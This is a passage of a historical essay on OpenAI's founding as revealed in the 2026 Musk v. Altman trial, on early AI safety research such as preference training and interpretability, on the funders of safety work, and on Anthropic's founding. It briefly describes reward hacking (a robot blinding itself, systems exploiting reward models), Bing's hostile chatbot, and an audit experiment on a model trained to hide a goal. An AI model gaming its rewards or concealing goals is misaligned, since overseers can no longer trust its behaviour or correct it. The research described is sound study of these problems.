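A year later the Future of Life Institute, a charity founded in 2014 to reduce risks from powerful technologies, held a conference in Puerto Rico for AI researchers and people worried about where AI research was heading. Many of them signed an open letter calling for research to keep AI beneficial, and Musk gave the institute $10 million to fund that research. By the summer the institute had chosen 37 projects. University researchers could now get money for a subject that had mostly been studied at Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's institutes. The gift shows that Musk cared about AI safety more than four months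 before the first surviving email about what became OpenAI.

Most of the evidence about OpenAI's founding comes from a lawsuit. In 2024 Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and another co-founder, Greg Brockman, alleging that they had turned a charity into a business and enriched themselves. The trial began in Oakland, California, in April 2026 and made years of private messages public. The witnesses had a lot at stake. Brockman valued his share of OpenAI at about $30 billion, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), and Musk owned a competitor, xAI. Their messages from the time are better evidence than the testimony they gave about ten years later, although each side's lawyers chose which messages to emphasise.

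### The quarrel and the emails

Musk testified that he met Page in 2015 and that Page predicted AI would bring utopia. When Musk worried about the risks, Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over future digital life forms. Musk told the court that this insult is the reason OpenAI exists (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*).

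That explanation rests on Musk's testimony alone. He was asking the court to see him as the wronged founder of a charity, and it helped his case if the charity had begun with his fear for humanity. Even if Page used exactly those words, only Musk can say how much they influenced him.

In the surviving emails, the proposal comes from Altman, who then ran the start-up funder Y Combinator. On 25 May 2015 he wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" owned by a nonprofit. Musk replied two hours later that this was probably worth a conversation. If Musk's quarrel with Page came after that date, it can't have prompted Altman's proposal, though it may have made Musk keener to accept it.

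Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* describes the plan Altman sent a month later. Seven to ten researchers would start work in a spare Y Combinator building. Five people would govern the project: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Safety would be "a first-class requirement". Musk agreed to everything. In October Altman still hoped to get money from Gates, but expected Mark Zuckerberg to decline because Facebook had its own AI laboratory.

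The founders still hadn't settled OpenAI's legal form a few weeks before the launch. In November Musk suggested an independent charity in one email and "a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit", an ordinary company beside a charity, in another. He also told Brockman to announce $1 billion in funding, because $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending, and he promised to cover whatever nobody else provided. Donations never came close to $1 billion, and he didn't have to keep that promise in full. According to OpenAI's own figures, reported by Fortune (2024), the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk, under a third of the total, and more than $90 million from other donors.

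Musk's help with recruiting may have been harder to replace. OpenAI first offered its founding researchers $175,000 a year, while Facebook had verbally offered one of them about $1.25 million. The most important recruit was Ilya Sutskever, a Google researcher who had helped write the program that won an image recognition contest in 2012. On 11 December 2015, hours before the public announcement, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone. Musk asked whether Sutskever had given a solid yes and offered to telephone anyone who was wavering. Altman answered that Sutskever had just given his word. The day after the launch, OpenAI raised every founding salary by $100,000.

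The founders saw safety mainly as a question of who would control AI. Musk wanted to spread the technology widely so that no company could monopolise it, and his first choice of name for OpenAI was "Freemind", as the opposite of DeepMind. Three weeks after the launch, a correspondent warned him that publishing everything could increase the danger. Sutskever partly agreed. He wrote that if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, openness could help somebody unscrupulous with a lot of hardware, so OpenAI should share less as it got closer to AGI. Until then, he thought, openness would help it recruit. Altman had also suggested a safety board that would have to approve the release of anything dangerous. Neither idea addressed how to make a very capable machine do what its makers intended.

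### Without the quarrel

In February 2023, Altman texted Musk, "I don't think OpenAI would have happened without you" (Fortune, 2026). Altman was asking Musk to stop attacking the company, so he had a reason to flatter him, but he was also giving Musk credit that he could have kept for himself.

Musk may have been essential to OpenAI's founding, but he would very probably have said yes to Altman even without the quarrel with Page. He had invested in DeepMind, praised Bostrom's book and paid for the Puerto Rico grants, and he saw Google as the danger.

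Suppose Musk had an 80% chance of joining. The chance of a new independent laboratory with a safety mission by the end of 2016 might have been 80% with him and 35% without him, since Altman had a building, lawyers and a list of rich acquaintances but no firm promise from Gates. On those guesses, Musk's decision explains about 16% of the variance in whether such a laboratory existed by then. By the end of 2020, other people would have had time to start one. If the chances were then 90% with Musk and 70% without him, his decision explains about 5% of the variance.

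The quarrel explains a much smaller share of the variance, because it mattered only through its effect on Musk. Suppose the quarrel had a 50% chance of happening, and Musk was certain to join if it happened but only 60% likely to join if it didn't. Even on this generous estimate of its influence, the quarrel explains only about 4% of the variance in the 2016 outcome. If it raised his chance of joining from 75% to 85%, the share is below 1%.

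Google would have had rivals in any case, since Facebook was already competing for the same researchers. It is less clear whether the safety mission would have existed without the quarrel. Altman put safety into his plan before Musk had contributed any of the wording, which suggests that it would have. But Altman was writing to Musk, who was famous for worrying about AI, and he knew what would appeal to him. He might have emphasized safety less if he had been asking Zuckerberg for the money.

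### The cost of computing

In June 2017 Sutskever explained to Musk why the work was about to become expensive. In the past, a laboratory with more computers could run more experiments at once but could not make any single experiment much bigger, so a university could keep up with Google. Several groups had since learned to combine hundreds of processors on one experiment and could run experiments 100 times larger in about the same time. The smallest cluster that could compete was now 10 to 100 times larger.

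A month later he asked for an increase from 600 graphics processors to 5,000. He estimated that over the next year the hardware would cost no more than $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run. Spending would then have to grow exponentially, though he thought less than $10 billion of hardware would be enough for AGI.

Donors could have paid for the first year. Musk had been giving $5 million a quarter, or $20 million a year, and Sutskever's hardware would have cost at most $18 million. The problem was that the cost would keep growing. If it tripled every year, a rate invented here for illustration, it would rise from $18 million in the first year to nearly $1.5 billion in the fifth.

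On 11 August 2017 OpenAI's program beat a top professional in a one-on-one match of the video game Dota 2. *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Altman told the jury Musk was impressed and immediately wanted to find "way more capital". Sutskever testified that the victory began the discussion of a for-profit company, and that progress in AI needs a big computer because the brain is a big computer.

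Messages from the time support most of this testimony, but they show that the discussion began earlier. Musk called the win "the triggering event" that night, but he had written in December 2016 that making OpenAI a nonprofit might have been a mistake, because it lacked urgency. On 13 July 2017, four weeks before the match, Brockman wrote in a text that he and Sutskever agreed with Musk that a nonprofit might no longer be right. OpenAI (2024) published the text in its account of the dispute. If the program had lost, the founders would probably have had the same argument a little later.

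### The dispute over control

The founders agreed to form a company and then fought over who would run it. Musk wanted to be chief executive, own more than half the shares and appoint four directors. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", though he expected this to change quickly as the board grew to 12 or 16 people. The others almost accepted. Field lists a share table that Brockman and Sutskever proposed in September 2017, which gave Musk 51.20% and the other three founders 11.01% each. On 15 September Musk's wealth manager registered the new company.

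Brockman and Sutskever changed their minds within the week. On 20 September they wrote to Musk and Altman that they had realised their mistake the day before, while considering their final commitment. They told Musk that his terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They asked Altman why he wanted the title of chief executive so much and whether AGI was really his main motive. Nine minutes later Musk replied that he'd had enough and would give no more money until they committed to staying. He had already held back his quarterly donation in August. Altman wrote the next morning that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

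The founders then looked for other sources of money. Brockman and Sutskever believed that a determined effort could raise hundreds of millions of dollars in donations, while Altman was confident only of tens of millions. Holden Karnofsky, who ran the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, disliked the for-profit plan and may have offered more money if OpenAI remained a nonprofit. Altman mentioned $100 million, but Karnofsky had not firmly committed. The founders also considered selling a digital currency, but the idea worried some of the safety staff, and Musk refused to support it.

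On 31 January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was on a path to certain failure against Google. Brockman replied that the people OpenAI had approached for money had an "appetite for donations" and a "very large appetite for investments". Andrej Karpathy, a researcher Musk had hired away from OpenAI to work at Tesla, estimated that Google's DeepMind had spent about $250 million in 2016, excluding computing. Karpathy suggested that Tesla should fund OpenAI's research. According to OpenAI, Musk offered a budget of $1 billion if the laboratory joined Tesla, but its staff did not want to work there. Musk left OpenAI's board on 20 February 2018.

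On 26 December Musk wrote to his former partners that OpenAI had no chance of mattering beside Google without a dramatic change. He said even several hundred million dollars would be too little, because the work needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". Nine days earlier Altman had told him that OpenAI had enough money for about two years, even if it grew aggressively. OpenAI could therefore keep operating, but it didn't have enough money to compete with Google.

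OpenAI announced its for-profit arm in March 2019. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the new company. Only a minority of board members could own shares in the business, and only those without shares could vote when investors' interests conflicted with the mission. Later that year Microsoft invested $1 billion, more than seven times the roughly $135 million that OpenAI says its nonprofit raised in donations.

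Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told the jury that most people at the company had been very sceptical of OpenAI's claims, which suggests that the investment was less certain than it looks now. But Microsoft was looking for a way to compete with Google in AI research, and OpenAI wanted data centres that only a very large company could build. Microsoft had also shown some interest before the founders fell out. In September 2016 it offered OpenAI $60 million worth of computing for $10 million, and agreed to drop a clause about promoting its products when Musk and Altman objected.

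### Could OpenAI have stayed a nonprofit?

The rejected options are good counterfactuals under Capoccia and Kelemen's minimal-rewrite rule because they are unusually well documented and Brockman and Sutskever came within about a day of accepting one of them.

| What Musk does | Likely form of OpenAI in 2019 | Who controls it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wins control in September 2017 | A for-profit company, about 18 months earlier than in reality | Musk at first, then perhaps a larger board |
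| Moves it into Tesla in early 2018 | Part of a listed car company | Tesla's management |
| Stays as a donor | A nonprofit, probably preparing a commercial arm | The nonprofit's board |
| Leaves, as he did | A nonprofit with a capped-profit company | The nonprofit's board |

The nonprofit has much chance of lasting only in the third row, which requires Musk to give far more than he ever had. In 2015 he had promised to cover any shortfall from a billion dollars, but he stopped a $5 million payment when the negotiations went badly. An organisation that needed hundreds of millions a year from him would also have been under his control in practice, whatever its legal form.

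Musk, Altman, Sutskever and Scott all described the same financial pressure. Their agreement is persuasive partly because Musk and Altman were on opposite sides, and the emails support it. But only people who had decided to compete at the frontier faced this pressure. In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI treated competing there as necessary because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". A smaller OpenAI could have lived on donations and studied how to make other companies' systems safe, though it would probably have lost many of its best researchers, since Brockman said that pay was almost the only reason people left. Once the founders had chosen to compete, someone else in Altman's position would very likely have sought investors too.

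Donors might also have funded more of the work. Karan Girotra, a Cornell professor whom O'Brien interviewed, said that nonprofit money alone can build big things, but that uncertainty about AI made it a risky investment in those years. The same uncertainty put off many people at Microsoft. Investors could hope for a hundredfold return in exchange for the risk, while the mission was the only reason for donors to give.

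Suppose that, in the summer of 2017, Musk had a 60% chance of leaving. OpenAI was then perhaps 95% likely to have a commercial arm by the end of 2020 if he left, and 80% likely if he stayed, as owner or donor. On these figures, his departure accounts for about 6% of the variance in whether OpenAI turned commercial. It accounts for 25% of the variance in whether a nonprofit board controlled the laboratory in 2019, for which chances of 80% if he left and 30% if he stayed seem reasonable. The personal dispute mainly affected the form of the company. It left a charity's board in charge of a business that needed billions of dollars, and in November 2023 that board dismissed Altman.

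Not everyone accepts that cost was the main motive. In comments to Axios for *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost*, Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, concluded from the founders' behaviour that they wanted power. The struggle over shares and titles provides plenty of evidence for his view. But the cost of hardware explains why all the founders, including those who resisted Musk, came to want a company in the same summer, and a desire for power doesn't. Personal ambition better explains why they couldn't agree on who should lead it.

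### What the jury decided

On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial and about two hours of deliberation, nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding. Goldman (2026) reports in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the court dismissed Musk's claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment as untimely. It also dismissed his claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach the trust.

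Legal time limits barred Musk from suing over harm that occurred before certain dates. According to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026), the cut-off was in August or November 2021 for two of the counts and in August 2022 for the third. Jurors found that any harm to Musk had occurred before these dates. The Decoder (2026) reported that they answered only the questions about time limits on the verdict form.

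The jurors therefore did not decide whether the founders had created a charitable trust through their dealings with Musk, whether Altman and Brockman had broken it, or whether they had unjustly enriched themselves. They never had to decide whether Page's insult led to OpenAI, as Musk claimed. A finding in Musk's favour would not have ended the case, since the judge had set aside a second phase for remedies, according to Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial*. Musk wanted the court to remove Altman from the board and undo the for-profit structure.

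By then OpenAI had changed its structure again, in October 2025. After almost a year of negotiation with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the business became a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated mission as well as profit. The nonprofit kept 26% and some special governance rights, while Microsoft held 27% (Murray and Andhov, 2026). Murray and Andhov, two legal scholars, argue in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* that Musk's case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to hold nonprofits to their purpose, because a donor can sue too late or for his own reasons.

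Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In late May his lawyers were preparing the appeal and a possible second phase on his antitrust claims (Swift, 2026, *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*). A July report in International Business Times mentions only Musk's promise to appeal in the suit over OpenAI's founding, and the appeal in its headline is from a separate case in which xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets. Murray and Andhov expect any appeal to be about a narrow point of law, such as when a reasonable person would have realised that OpenAI had changed. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult to win because the jury had decided a question of fact on substantial evidence.

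## Research problems, donors and the founding of Anthropic, 2016 to 2022

When OpenAI opened in December 2015, research on controlling advanced AI was mostly mathematics about imaginary agents. Yudkowsky's institute, which now called itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), studied models such as AIXI, Marcus Hutter's description of a perfect reasoner with unlimited computing power. Nobody can build AIXI, so researchers can't test safety ideas on it. By 2022 most new work was on neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting millions or billions of numbers. Much of it took place inside the companies building the largest networks.

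*Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports the view of Evan Hubinger, who has worked at both MIRI and Anthropic, that theory was the best anyone could do while there were no capable general-purpose models to experiment on. He said experiments had looked much less promising only three or four years earlier. On this account, the research changed because models improved, and researchers had little choice. That fits the years after about 2019, but a few people had begun moving from theory to experiments in 2016, when the best neural networks played board games and labelled photographs.

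### Five problems and a cleaning robot

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) is about accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour caused by poor design. It uses the example of an office-cleaning robot to illustrate five problems. Three of the six authors worked at Google, and the others were at OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley.

| Problem | What the robot might do |
| --- | --- |
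| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way |
| Reward hacking | Disable its own vision so that it finds no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Throw out somebody's phone, because it can't ask about every object |
| Safe exploration | Try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
| Distributional shift | Use methods on a factory floor that are safe only in an office |

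The designers could protect the vase by penalising the robot for every difference between the room and its starting state, but the robot would then also try to stop people from moving things. They could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. That works until the robot is carrying a heavy box, when doing nothing is dangerous. They could also penalise the robot for having influence, but the usual mathematical measure of influence counts a button that cuts the power to a million homes as a single bit, because the robot can only press it or not press it.

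The tone of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* mattered as much as its list of problems. Amodei and colleagues argued that researchers could discuss accidents productively without invoking superintelligence, and they described MIRI's work as "at a more philosophical level". Roytburg and Miller (2025, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*) credit the 2016 paper with turning the worries of Bostrom and Yudkowsky into a technical agenda. A young researcher could now publish on side effects at an ordinary conference without defending any view about the end of the world, which removed much of the risk to reputation that had kept earlier academics away.

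Musk's 2015 gift to the Future of Life Institute played a small part in the paper by supporting one of its authors, Paul Christiano. A similar paper would probably have appeared within a year or two without the grant. Two of the authors had already written informally about AI safety, and the research priorities that accompanied the 2015 open letter briefly discussed accidents. The endorsement of researchers at Google's main AI laboratory would have been harder to replace.

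### Training from human preferences

A year later, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) presented a method for training AI systems to pursue goals that people can recognise but can't write down, such as a graceful backflip. The paper was a collaboration between OpenAI and DeepMind, which existed partly to compete with each other. Christiano had by then joined OpenAI, where he eventually ran the language model alignment team, according to Filan (2021). His co-authors included Dario Amodei, who had also moved to OpenAI, and Jan Leike and Shane Legg of DeepMind.

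Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to earn a high score, called the reward. Normally a programmer writes the formula for the reward. Here a second neural network, the reward model, learns it from people:

1. The system acts in a simulated world and produces short clips of its behaviour.
2. A person watches two clips, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one.
3. The reward model adjusts its scores to fit the choices people have made so far.
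4. The system trains to earn high scores from the reward model, and its new behaviour supplies new clips.

If the reward model gives two clips total scores of a and b, it predicts that the person will prefer the first with probability e^a ÷ (e^a + e^b). Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. Chess ratings turn a gap in points into a chance of winning in much the same way. When a person makes a choice that the model gave a low probability, training shifts the scores to raise that probability. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted chance at 95%.

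Contractors made the comparisons after reading a sentence or two about each task, and took three to five seconds for each one. In the tests with simulated robots they made 700 comparisons, which takes between 35 minutes and an hour. The system learned most of the standard tasks from between fifteen minutes and five hours of feedback, without seeing the true score. The backflip took about an hour of human time. The method also allowed a new form of reward hacking, in which a system can learn to exploit mistakes in the reward model. Collecting fresh comparisons throughout training helped to prevent this.

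The idea of learning from human ratings or rankings wasn't new. Christiano and colleagues cite more than ten earlier works on it, and say that theirs follows "the same basic approach" as two by Akrour and colleagues from 2012 and 2014. Those earlier systems solved small problems using features that a programmer had chosen. The new work collected about a hundred times as many comparisons, for less than ten times as much human time, and applied them to large neural networks. In Merton's terms, the idea was already a multiple. Fewer researchers were likely to spend a small team's limited time on scaling it up, since Christiano later recalled that most machine learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought human judgements were too expensive to train on.

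### The hardware lottery

Preference training assumed that AI would continue to be built from neural networks, which owed their success partly to video games. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. By her account, researchers invented the main method for training neural networks in 1963, and others reinvented it in 1976 and 1988. But it needs huge numbers of simple multiplications, which ordinary processors handle badly. Graphics chips, designed for games and films, do many of them at once. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to recognise cats. A year later another team solved the same task with two cores and four graphics chips.

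Hooker calls this "a hardware fluke". If she is right, the safety agenda also depended on luck. Until the mid-1990s AI researchers favoured Lisp and Prolog, programming languages suited to rules of logic. A safety field built around rule-based systems might have focused on proving that sets of rules never lead to a forbidden action. It would have had much less use for interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, because programmers can read rules. Reward hacking would still have been a problem, since any system that pursues a badly written goal may meet it in a way its designers didn't intend.

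The fluke may have depended less on luck than it seems. Researchers had argued for highly parallel machines since the early 1980s, and some companies built them, but too few people bought them for the products to survive. Gamers later provided the demand. Once cheap parallel chips were available, several groups tried them on neural networks during the 2000s, so no single experimenter was essential. Hooker herself cautions that it is hard to model whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. According to *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023), researchers also influence hardware, because the software they write for a new kind of chip helps create a market for it.

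By 2016, the hardware lottery was over. Neural networks had been beating rival methods for four years, chip makers were designing products for them, and anyone choosing a safety problem could see which systems were likely to matter. Hardware therefore explains a great deal about the agenda's direction, but it added little luck after 2016. It may also keep the agenda focused on the same systems. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips optimised for transformers, the networks behind today's language models, could shut out alternatives that might have been better in the long run. Safety methods that depend on the details of transformers would then stay useful for longer than their merits alone would justify.

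### Would companies have done it anyway?

OpenAI used preference training, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. Some people in the safety movement concluded that their own side had made AI profitable. Two months later, Christiano (2023) defended the work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*. He had never believed that companies would do without RLHF for good. He wanted it early because the more ambitious methods he cared about, in which AI systems help people judge work too difficult to judge alone, also have to learn from expensive human feedback. He also thought that a safety community that avoided everything commercially useful would lack engineering skill when it needed it.

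Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He guessed that ChatGPT had sped up AI as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have, and he gave preference training at least half the credit. He also denied that anyone else would have done it soon. He wrote that GPT-3, from which ChatGPT's underlying model was developed, had been available for a year and a half, and that the only other capabilities-focused laboratory to have built its own preference training was Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI. GPT-3 had actually been available for almost two and a half years, which strengthens his argument.

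He overlooked DeepMind, which in September 2022 had described Sparrow, a chatbot it trained on human preferences. But DeepMind is also a poor example of independent discovery, because its staff had helped write the 2017 paper.

Christiano answered that ChatGPT had succeeded because it talked directly to ordinary users, was easy to try, and came after two years of progress that the public had hardly noticed. He thought training it on examples of good conversations would have worked about as well. OpenAI had sold one model trained on good examples and a later one trained on preferences, and he had seen only modest differences between them. Another commenter objected that average scores on ordinary tasks are a poor measure of how a chatbot behaves when thousands of strangers try to make it misbehave.

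In February 2023, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot was hostile to users. One outside observer guessed that Microsoft had trained it on conversations without using preferences, and Habryka took this as evidence that preference training had no adequate substitute. That evidence depends on a guess about Microsoft's methods. If companies cannot sell a chatbot without preference training, then preference training had a large effect, but every company with a chatbot to sell also had a strong reason to discover it.

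Christiano called the $10 billion figure totally unreasonable until Habryka explained that he was counting between $200 billion and $500 billion of AI investment a year, which made it an increase of 2 to 5%. Christiano then said he could probably agree. They still disagreed about how much the release of ChatGPT had sped up the arrival of powerful AI. Christiano guessed one to four weeks, while Habryka's estimate was closer to eight to sixteen. In a footnote added much later to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano estimated the effect of his own work at OpenAI, including early language models, at "a few days".

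All these numbers are guesses, and Christiano had an obvious interest in a low estimate. But he volunteered two points against himself. The methods he had hoped to build on top of preference training needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected, so safety researchers could have waited for companies to develop the basic technique. He also thought the case against safety-minded people helping to train large language models at all was stronger than the case against preference training in particular.

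The dispute is mostly about timing. Suppose there was a 50% chance that safety researchers would take up preference training in 2017. Suppose also that the chance of a leading chatbot using it by the end of 2022 was 80% if they did and 40% if they didn't, since [other groups were publishing simpler ways to make models follow instructions] and might have stopped there. On those guesses, the researchers' choice explains about 17% of the variance in whether a leading chatbot used it by then. If the chances rise to 99% and 95% by the end of 2025, the choice explains little more than 1% of the variance at that date.

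### The argument over interpretability

People have had the same argument about interpretability, with different evidence. In 2026 a former journalist published an admission that he had misjudged AI. In 2015 he had attended a conference of effective altruists, members of a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, and had worried that speculation about AI was distracting them from poverty and animal welfare. There he met Chris Olah, who was then at Google and soon co-wrote *Concrete Problems*. In 2026 he wrote that Olah had more or less founded the study of the mechanisms inside neural networks.

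A sceptic replied online that companies would have paid for this research anyway, because customers don't want a product that nobody can explain, and he doubted that it had achieved much. A defender pointed to an experiment in which researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, some of them with interpretability tools, while a team that could only talk to the model failed. The sceptic compared this to killing cancer cells in a dish, which doesn't show that a treatment will work in patients.

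A third participant noticed that the two were discussing different things. The experiment bears on whether interpretability works, not on whether anyone would have developed it without the safety movement. The defender then gave a rough count, by company, of citations to recent interpretability papers. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had more than OpenAI, and all other companies had far fewer. He called his search dumb, and Anthropic's habit of publishing on its own website distorts its figures.

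By a crude count, the research was concentrated in laboratories where people who cared about safety were founders or held senior posts. If customer demand had produced it, companies selling similar products would probably have done similar amounts. Size doesn't explain the pattern, because other very large companies did little. It also isn't obvious that customers want explanations that trace signals through a network. A bank may need to know why a model refused a loan, but it can often find out by changing the application and seeing what happens.

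Interpretability therefore seems to have depended more on chance than preference training, which improved the product straight away. Academics who study fairness and accountability could have done some of this work, since they also wanted to know how models reach decisions, but they mostly wanted explanations that the people affected by those decisions could use.

### What the movement thought it had done wrong

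McLean, working with the research organisation FAR AI, interviewed 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked each about the movement's mistakes.

| Mistake | Interviewees who raised it |
| --- | --- |
| Too much abstract argument and too little evidence | 9 |
| Too insular | 8 |
| Poor communication with the public | 6 |
| Helping to bring the leading AI companies into existence | 5 |
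| Deferring to a few leaders | 4 |
| Calling for a pause in AI development | 3 |
| Neglecting public opinion and government policy | 3 |

The counts are minimums because McLean didn't discuss every topic with every person. The eight people who said nothing about abstract argument can't be counted as defending it. He chose the interviewees partly for their seniority and variety and partly because he could reach them, and all of them took the idea of an AI catastrophe at least somewhat seriously. Much of the criticism was about MIRI, but none of the people he approached there was available. The interviews also took place after ChatGPT, when it was easy to see that experiments on language models had been the better choice.

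The evidence on insularity is better. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found that 83% of collaborations were within the same camp, and that 5% of the papers supplied more than 85% of the connections between the camps. They sorted the papers by keywords, a crude method, and left out the online forums where much safety research appears. Including the forums would probably have made safety researchers look more isolated.

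Several interviewees worried that the movement depended on the judgement of a few people. It depended on even fewer for its money.

### Two donors and a new company

Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky's grant-maker, got most of its money from the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2016 it gave about $5.6 million to start Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley. The next year it promised OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. In 2019 it gave $55 million to launch a centre for technology policy at Georgetown University. By 2023 its spending on AI safety had passed $300 million. Researchers it turned down had few other funders to ask.

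The field gained a second large donor in February 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who had become a billionaire through his cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the FTX Future Fund. Its goal was to give away at least $100 million in its first year and perhaps as much as $1 billion. By the end of June it had committed about $132 million to AI safety, pandemic prevention and other causes. The new fund made the field less dependent on Open Philanthropy, but it also led charities to hire staff based on Bankman-Fried's promises.

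The same circle funded Anthropic. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's head of research, left at the end of 2020, less than two years after the company set up its for-profit arm. He founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and five others, including Olah and Tom Brown, who had co-written the 2017 paper on preferences. Several of them had built GPT-3. McLean writes that they left because OpenAI wasn't sufficiently concerned about safety. Amodei has denied that OpenAI's deal with Microsoft was the cause, and has said that it made more sense to pursue his own vision than to keep arguing with somebody else's. The founders had good reason to prefer an explanation based on principle, and there is no court-ordered release of emails to check it against, as there is for OpenAI.

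After GPT-3, people who knew how to train such models could raise money easily, so some of OpenAI's senior staff would very likely have left to start companies. It was much less likely that so many of the people responsible for its safety research would leave together. The next well-known breakaway with safety as its declared purpose, Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence, wasn't founded until 2024. If Amodei's group had stayed, large companies would still have raced each other, but there would have been no second company that took preference training and interpretability seriously.

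Daniel Filan, one of McLean's interviewees, compared the three laboratories to oil companies. He said that if people terrified of climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, we might suspect that something had gone wrong. The comparison fits Anthropic better than DeepMind or OpenAI, because Anthropic's founders had already watched one safety-minded laboratory start a race with another.

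### The collapse of FTX

Jaan Tallinn, who had backed both Yudkowsky's institute and DeepMind, led Anthropic's first funding round of $124 million in May 2021, and Moskovitz also invested. In April 2022 the company raised another $580 million, about $500 million of it from FTX.

In early November 2022 customers rushed to withdraw their money from FTX, which could not pay them because it had secretly lent their deposits to Bankman-Fried's trading firm. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Grants that the fund had promised but not paid were worthless, and some charities that had already received money faced demands to return it. Effective altruism had presented Bankman-Fried as a model, and its reputation suffered badly.

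Anthropic survived because FTX had bought shares and paid for them. A creditor can't simply take back money a company received for its shares, so the shares passed to the lawyers handling the bankruptcy, who sold them in 2024 for more than $1.3 billion. The shares carried no votes and Bankman-Fried had no seat on the board, so his disgrace did not put anyone new in control of Anthropic. Open Philanthropy survived because its money came from Facebook, not cryptocurrency. Researchers kept their skills and results, and those with partly paid grants could apply to Open Philanthropy or look for work at the companies.

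The timing of FTX's collapse was lucky for Anthropic. If FTX had failed eight months earlier, before the second funding round, Anthropic would have had to raise $500 million from investors who had not yet seen ChatGPT. It might have raised less, or sold more control to a large technology company. If FTX had a 70% chance of investing, and Anthropic's chance of being a frontier developer by the end of 2023 was 85% with the money and 65% without it, the investment explains about 5% of the variance in whether Anthropic was one by then. The figure is low because other investors were becoming interested, and Google put about $300 million into Anthropic within months of the collapse.

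Anthropic may now bring the movement far more money than FTX ever promised. Its seven founders have pledged 80% of their wealth to charity, a pledge worth roughly $38 billion by one 2026 estimate. That is nearly ten times what Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, has ever given to all causes. Most of the pledged wealth is still in Anthropic shares, so charities hoping to scrutinise the company would depend on its success for their funding.

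## ChatGPT and the British turn to AI safety, 2022 to 2023

On 30 November 2022, less than three weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy, OpenAI released ChatGPT as what it called a research preview, free for anyone to use. It had already trained a better model, GPT-4, and planned to launch it in the new year. Journalists who later interviewed OpenAI's staff reported that managers had heard a rival, probably Anthropic, was preparing a chatbot, and had given employees about two weeks to get one ready using an older model. Staff bet on how many people would try it in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000, and ChatGPT passed a million in five days. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy, says it had 100 million monthly users by early 2023, which made it the fastest-growing app in history.

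OpenAI had a real rival in Anthropic, which had trained an early version of its chatbot, Claude, by the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly for fear of setting off a race. Google had been testing LaMDA, a model built for conversation, since 2021, but it had a search business and a reputation to protect, and it let few outsiders use the model. Meta put Galactica, a model for scientists, online two weeks before ChatGPT and withdrew it three days later, after users showed that it fluently made things up. Without ChatGPT, somebody would still have released a good public chatbot fairly soon, though it might have taken until GPT-4 was ready in March 2023, or longer if each company had kept waiting for another to take the risk.

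Suppose OpenAI was 60% likely to release a chatbot before the end of 2022, and the chance that some chatbot had a mass audience by June 2023 was 80% with that release and 45% without it. The release then explains about 13% of the variance in whether a chatbot had a mass audience by that date. For the end of 2024, with chances of perhaps 97% and 93%, it explains less than 1%. A few months' delay could still have mattered a good deal in London, because Britain had to hold a general election by January 2025 and the governing party was far behind in the polls.

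### Six months of warnings

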